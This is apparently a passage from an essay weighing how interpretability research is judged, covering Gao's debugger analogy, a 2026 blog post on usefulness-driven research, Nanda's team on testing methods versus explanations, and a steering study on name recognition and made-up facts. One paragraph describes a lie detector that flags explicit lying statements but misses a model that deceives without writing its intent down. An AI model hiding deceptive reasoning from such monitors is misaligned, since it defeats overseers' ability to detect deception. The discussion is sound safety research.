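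A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible, because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. Being certain of the answer to even one narrow question would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that could change the answer. Gao admits that the goal may be unattainable but considers it worth the risk. The debugger analogy doesn't depend on complete understanding, since programmers use debuggers on programs they only partly understand.

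### What a comparison with baselines selects for

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, raises another objection to judging research by its usefulness. It distinguishes two measures of progress, what researchers learn about a model and how well they can change or monitor it. Studying activations takes more work than writing prompts, and a project that does it has to outperform prompting to continue. The post argues that, over time, researchers will keep whatever improves the second measure and abandon work that would have taught them something.

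Nanda's team raises a related concern, that a lie detector could do very well on a test by looking for statements such as "I should lie now" in a model's reasoning, but miss a model that deceives people without writing this down. They recommend checking regularly whether success on a task still reflects progress toward the goal, but this wouldn't protect research that produces only an explanation.

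Their essay gives a better answer elsewhere, when it distinguishes methods from explanations. Someone who proposes a new method for a task has to compare it with simpler methods, while someone who proposes an explanation has to derive a nontrivial prediction from it and test it. Prompting is a serious alternative to a steering vector, because both change what a model does. But prompting doesn't explain the activations, so it isn't an alternative to the claim that a model stores the length of a line of text as a position on a curve. That claim should be tested against other explanations, such as a single direction whose strength grows with the number of characters.

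The blog post's main example is less convincing. The post argues that natural language autoencoders don't provide understanding because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description. This means researchers don't understand how the verbalizer works, but its description could still be correct about what the activation represents. The post's other objection, that the verbalizer may invent details, is more serious.

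### Where the positions meet

All these writers want research tested against evidence that could count against it. Gao proposes tests that current methods fail, Nanda's team asks for predictions that could turn out false, and Galileo's observations could have contradicted Copernicus's theory. They disagree about whether the evidence has to matter to people outside the field. Nanda's team prefers validation that doesn't rely on interpretability's own concepts, so they would trust a change in a model's behavior more than a convincing label on a dictionary entry. Gao is willing to judge an explanation by how well it accounts for the network itself.

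A project by Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso, which Nanda's team supervised, meets both standards fairly well. While studying why models make things up, they came across dictionary entries that seemed to depend on whether the model had learned any facts about a person or thing. This suggested that the model represents whether it recognizes a name. If so, changing these entries should affect whether it tries to answer, and it did. Steering in one direction made the model invent facts where it would normally have said it didn't know, and steering in the other made it claim ignorance about simple questions it could answer. The search that found the entries didn't use refusals, so their effect on refusals is unlikely to be an accident of the search.
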